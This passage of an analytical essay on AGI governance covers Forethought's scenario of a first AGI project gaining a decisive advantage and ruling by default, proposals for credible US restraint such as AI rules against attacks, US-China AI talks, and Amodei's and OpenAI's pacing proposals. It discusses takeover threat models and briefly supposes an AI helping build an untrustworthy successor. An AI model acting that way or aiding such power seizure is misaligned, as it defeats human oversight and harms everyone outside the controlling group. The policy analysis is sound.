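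Building a powerful enforcer early risks tyranny before anyone knows whether the enforcer is needed. Some preparations carry much less of that risk. Governments can train inspectors, open lines of communication and agree in advance on who decides what in an emergency, without giving anyone the means to rule the others.

### A guardian that nobody planned

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is a short note that the institute describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. It sets out four steps by which the first project to build AGI could become a world government by default.

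1. The project learns to make AGI follow instructions reliably. Somebody has to choose the AGI's constitution, interpret it and amend it, and the obvious candidate is the project's own governing board.
2. The AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, before anyone else catches up.
3. The project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, rapidly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence.
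4. The project decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could make it do so.

One project could gain enough of a lead to disarm its rivals only if an intelligence explosion were fast, sustained and concentrated. If progress is slow, rivals have time to catch up. If it soon stalls, the leader's advantage may be too small to disarm anyone. If the project needs other countries' chips or equipment, they can demand a share of control in return. Forethought thinks nobody yet knows how an explosion would go, but that the evidence doesn't rule out this dangerous combination.

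A private company is the least likely to complete the process, because its government could watch it and take it over. No higher authority could do that to a government's project, though other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until they received copies of the models. A group of governments would be harder to pressure, since it would have more military force and might include the entire chip supply chain. Forethought still tentatively prefers such a group. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, whereas an AGI that answered to a chief executive could make him a dictator.

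Forethought would limit membership to democracies. It expects the United States to refuse a fully global arrangement, and fears that pushing for one would lead the US to go ahead alone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

Another of its arguments for limited membership is weaker. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold, so Forethought infers that the second change adds much less moral diversity. But by that measure, replacing a dictator with a junta of a hundred people would matter more than giving the vote to the rest of humanity.

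Countries might create digital citizens, so the voting rules have to allow for populations that could grow very fast. Suppose a project has two members, one with 300 million people and one with 100 million. If each citizen had one vote, the smaller country could create 800 million digital citizens and control 75% of the votes. Forethought would therefore give each country a fixed share, weighted so that small countries do not get far more votes per person than large ones. Shares of 75% and 25% would keep the smaller country from taking over, but Forethought acknowledges the tension this creates, since after the expansion each of the smaller country's citizens would have a ninth of the voting power of a citizen in the larger one. The weights could also make membership meaningless for the other countries if one country held 51% of the votes. It would win every decision made by simple majority,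 so the others could restrain it only if important decisions required a larger majority.

All of this would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, when AGI could help people design something better. The precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organization that began under interim rules in 1964 and replaced them in 1973. Members unhappy with its rules could still send many of their calls by undersea cable. Members of an AGI project might have no such alternative, and whoever controlled the project might prefer to keep the interim rules.

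More than seven billion people could live outside the coalition. An accident in the project might kill them, yet they would have no vote in the body that might end up governing them. They would depend on its good will to keep its promise to leave them alone, as Pettit's slaves depend on a kindly master. Their governments might steal the models, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the project. Forethought would offer these governments large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty, but would be reluctant to give authoritarian ones much formal power.

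### Can the strongest state make a believable promise?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest look for assurances that the United States, as the likely leader, could give its rivals. They describe two difficulties. Losses that would restrain America today might seem trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. America's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and great power can change people. Rivals have the same reasons to doubt the promises of any rising state.

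Suppose, for example, that dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government. A promise would restrain that government only if it would lose at least 100 by breaking its word, far more than a president loses from most embarrassments. Giving up 10 in advance as a gesture of good will would not distinguish a peaceful government from an aggressive one, because an aggressive government would also give up 10 to avoid an attack and gain 100 later.

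Patell and Guest look for commitments that would change what America could gain by attacking, or what it could do at all.

| Commitment | Why rivals might believe it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A public promise to respect other states' independence | Breaking it would damage America's reputation | A dominant state might not need a good reputation |
| Respect for sovereignty among the rules that AI systems learn to follow | The systems might refuse to help with an attack | Training is unreliable, and officials could remove the rule |
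| A law requiring Congress to be consulted before a first strike | More people could object in time | An AI attack might not meet the law's definition of war |
| American AI chips kept abroad and used remotely | The host country could destroy them after an attack | America might seize them or no longer need them |
| Weapons that can fire only in reply to an attack | They would be useless for a first strike | Somebody might fool their sensors or secretly build ordinary weapons |
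| Automatic shutdown of military data centres after a first strike | Nobody would have to dare to punish America | A rival might fake the evidence that triggers it |

The first three arrangements could begin soon but are weak, and the others are speculative. Details matter even for an ordinary law. A bill introduced in Congress in 2014 defined significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition would not cover an attack by machines that took an afternoon.

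Automatic punishment has a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China rejected the result. Iran could not stop the sanctions from returning, but a state with a decisive advantage might be able to block a similar punishment.

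Several problems remain unsolved. Rivals would have to verify that America's known AI systems would refuse to attack them, and that America had no secret systems that would agree to do so. A trustworthy system might help build an untrustworthy successor, or invent a weapon that worked without AI. Rules that nobody could remove would address some of these problems, but they would make it harder to correct a badly designed AI.

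Restraint looks more promising if rivals are uncertain, as they probably would be. Suppose a rival expects to lose 40 in a war that would certainly stop the American project, and 100 if America takes away its independence. It will attack only if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above 40%. That chance depends on whether dominance is possible, whether America will achieve it, and whether America will then abuse it. If the rival thinks each step is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is about 51% and it attacks. If partial reassurances lower the last figure to 60%, the combined chance falls to about 38% and it holds back. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several imperfect measures.

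Even a perfect promise of this kind would prevent only one danger, because a dominant America that left everyone alone would not stop a state that allowed its laboratories to make pandemic viruses.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

America and China have started to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to any restraint that either could check. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that when President Trump hosted President Xi in September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control.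 The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

These talks make the existing balance of power safer. A call on the new channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But neither country has accepted limits, let in inspectors or specified penalties, so there is nothing to enforce yet.

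### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed domestic laws as well as diplomacy. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. It proposed three steps: put outside evaluators inside AI companies, have democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and seek coordination with China while keeping controls on chip exports. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

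Inside America, this would be inspection backed by the national government. But Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably see the whole plan as a careful way for democracies to stay ahead, and so as a step towards the coalition that Forethought describes.

So far the plan depends on companies acting voluntarily. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, calls for similar steps but is also voluntary. Anthropic has admitted evaluators, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wholly inadequate. He had compared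 Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day promise, he changed the 50 to 85.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is much shorter. He would pause research to show China that America was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If he is right about the years required, no American law can be enough by itself.

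David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects from the opposite side. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), he told Amodei in September to go ahead and slow down, since Anthropic was the frontier, and to stop pretending it needed anyone's permission. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, likewise called safety the companies' responsibility. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken, which is the usual reason for wanting a common rule.

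Sacks's October objection is stronger. Anthropic had drafted a bill that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about seven million hours to do that many operations. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But a dangerous model is no safer because a small company trained it, and better methods mean that 10²⁵ operations can produce a more capable model every year.

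In December, Axios reported that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, also distrusts a plan from the company he thinks is winning the race. This distrust is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it doesn't show whether a speed limit is a good idea.

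### OpenAI's evolving limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the rival company OpenAI, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI laboratories should agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each one. Altman and Brockman also value competition, partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power.

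Their proposal is closest to mutual inspection, with companies in place of states. Its rule is short, like a catastrophe floor, but it would restrict what companies may build instead of listing forbidden acts. It names no body to judge the safeguards and no penalty for a company that goes ahead without them. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if outsiders set the limits and can refuse to raise them. If the laboratories set them, each will want a higher limit whenever its next model is ready, and a laboratory that never signed can ignore them.
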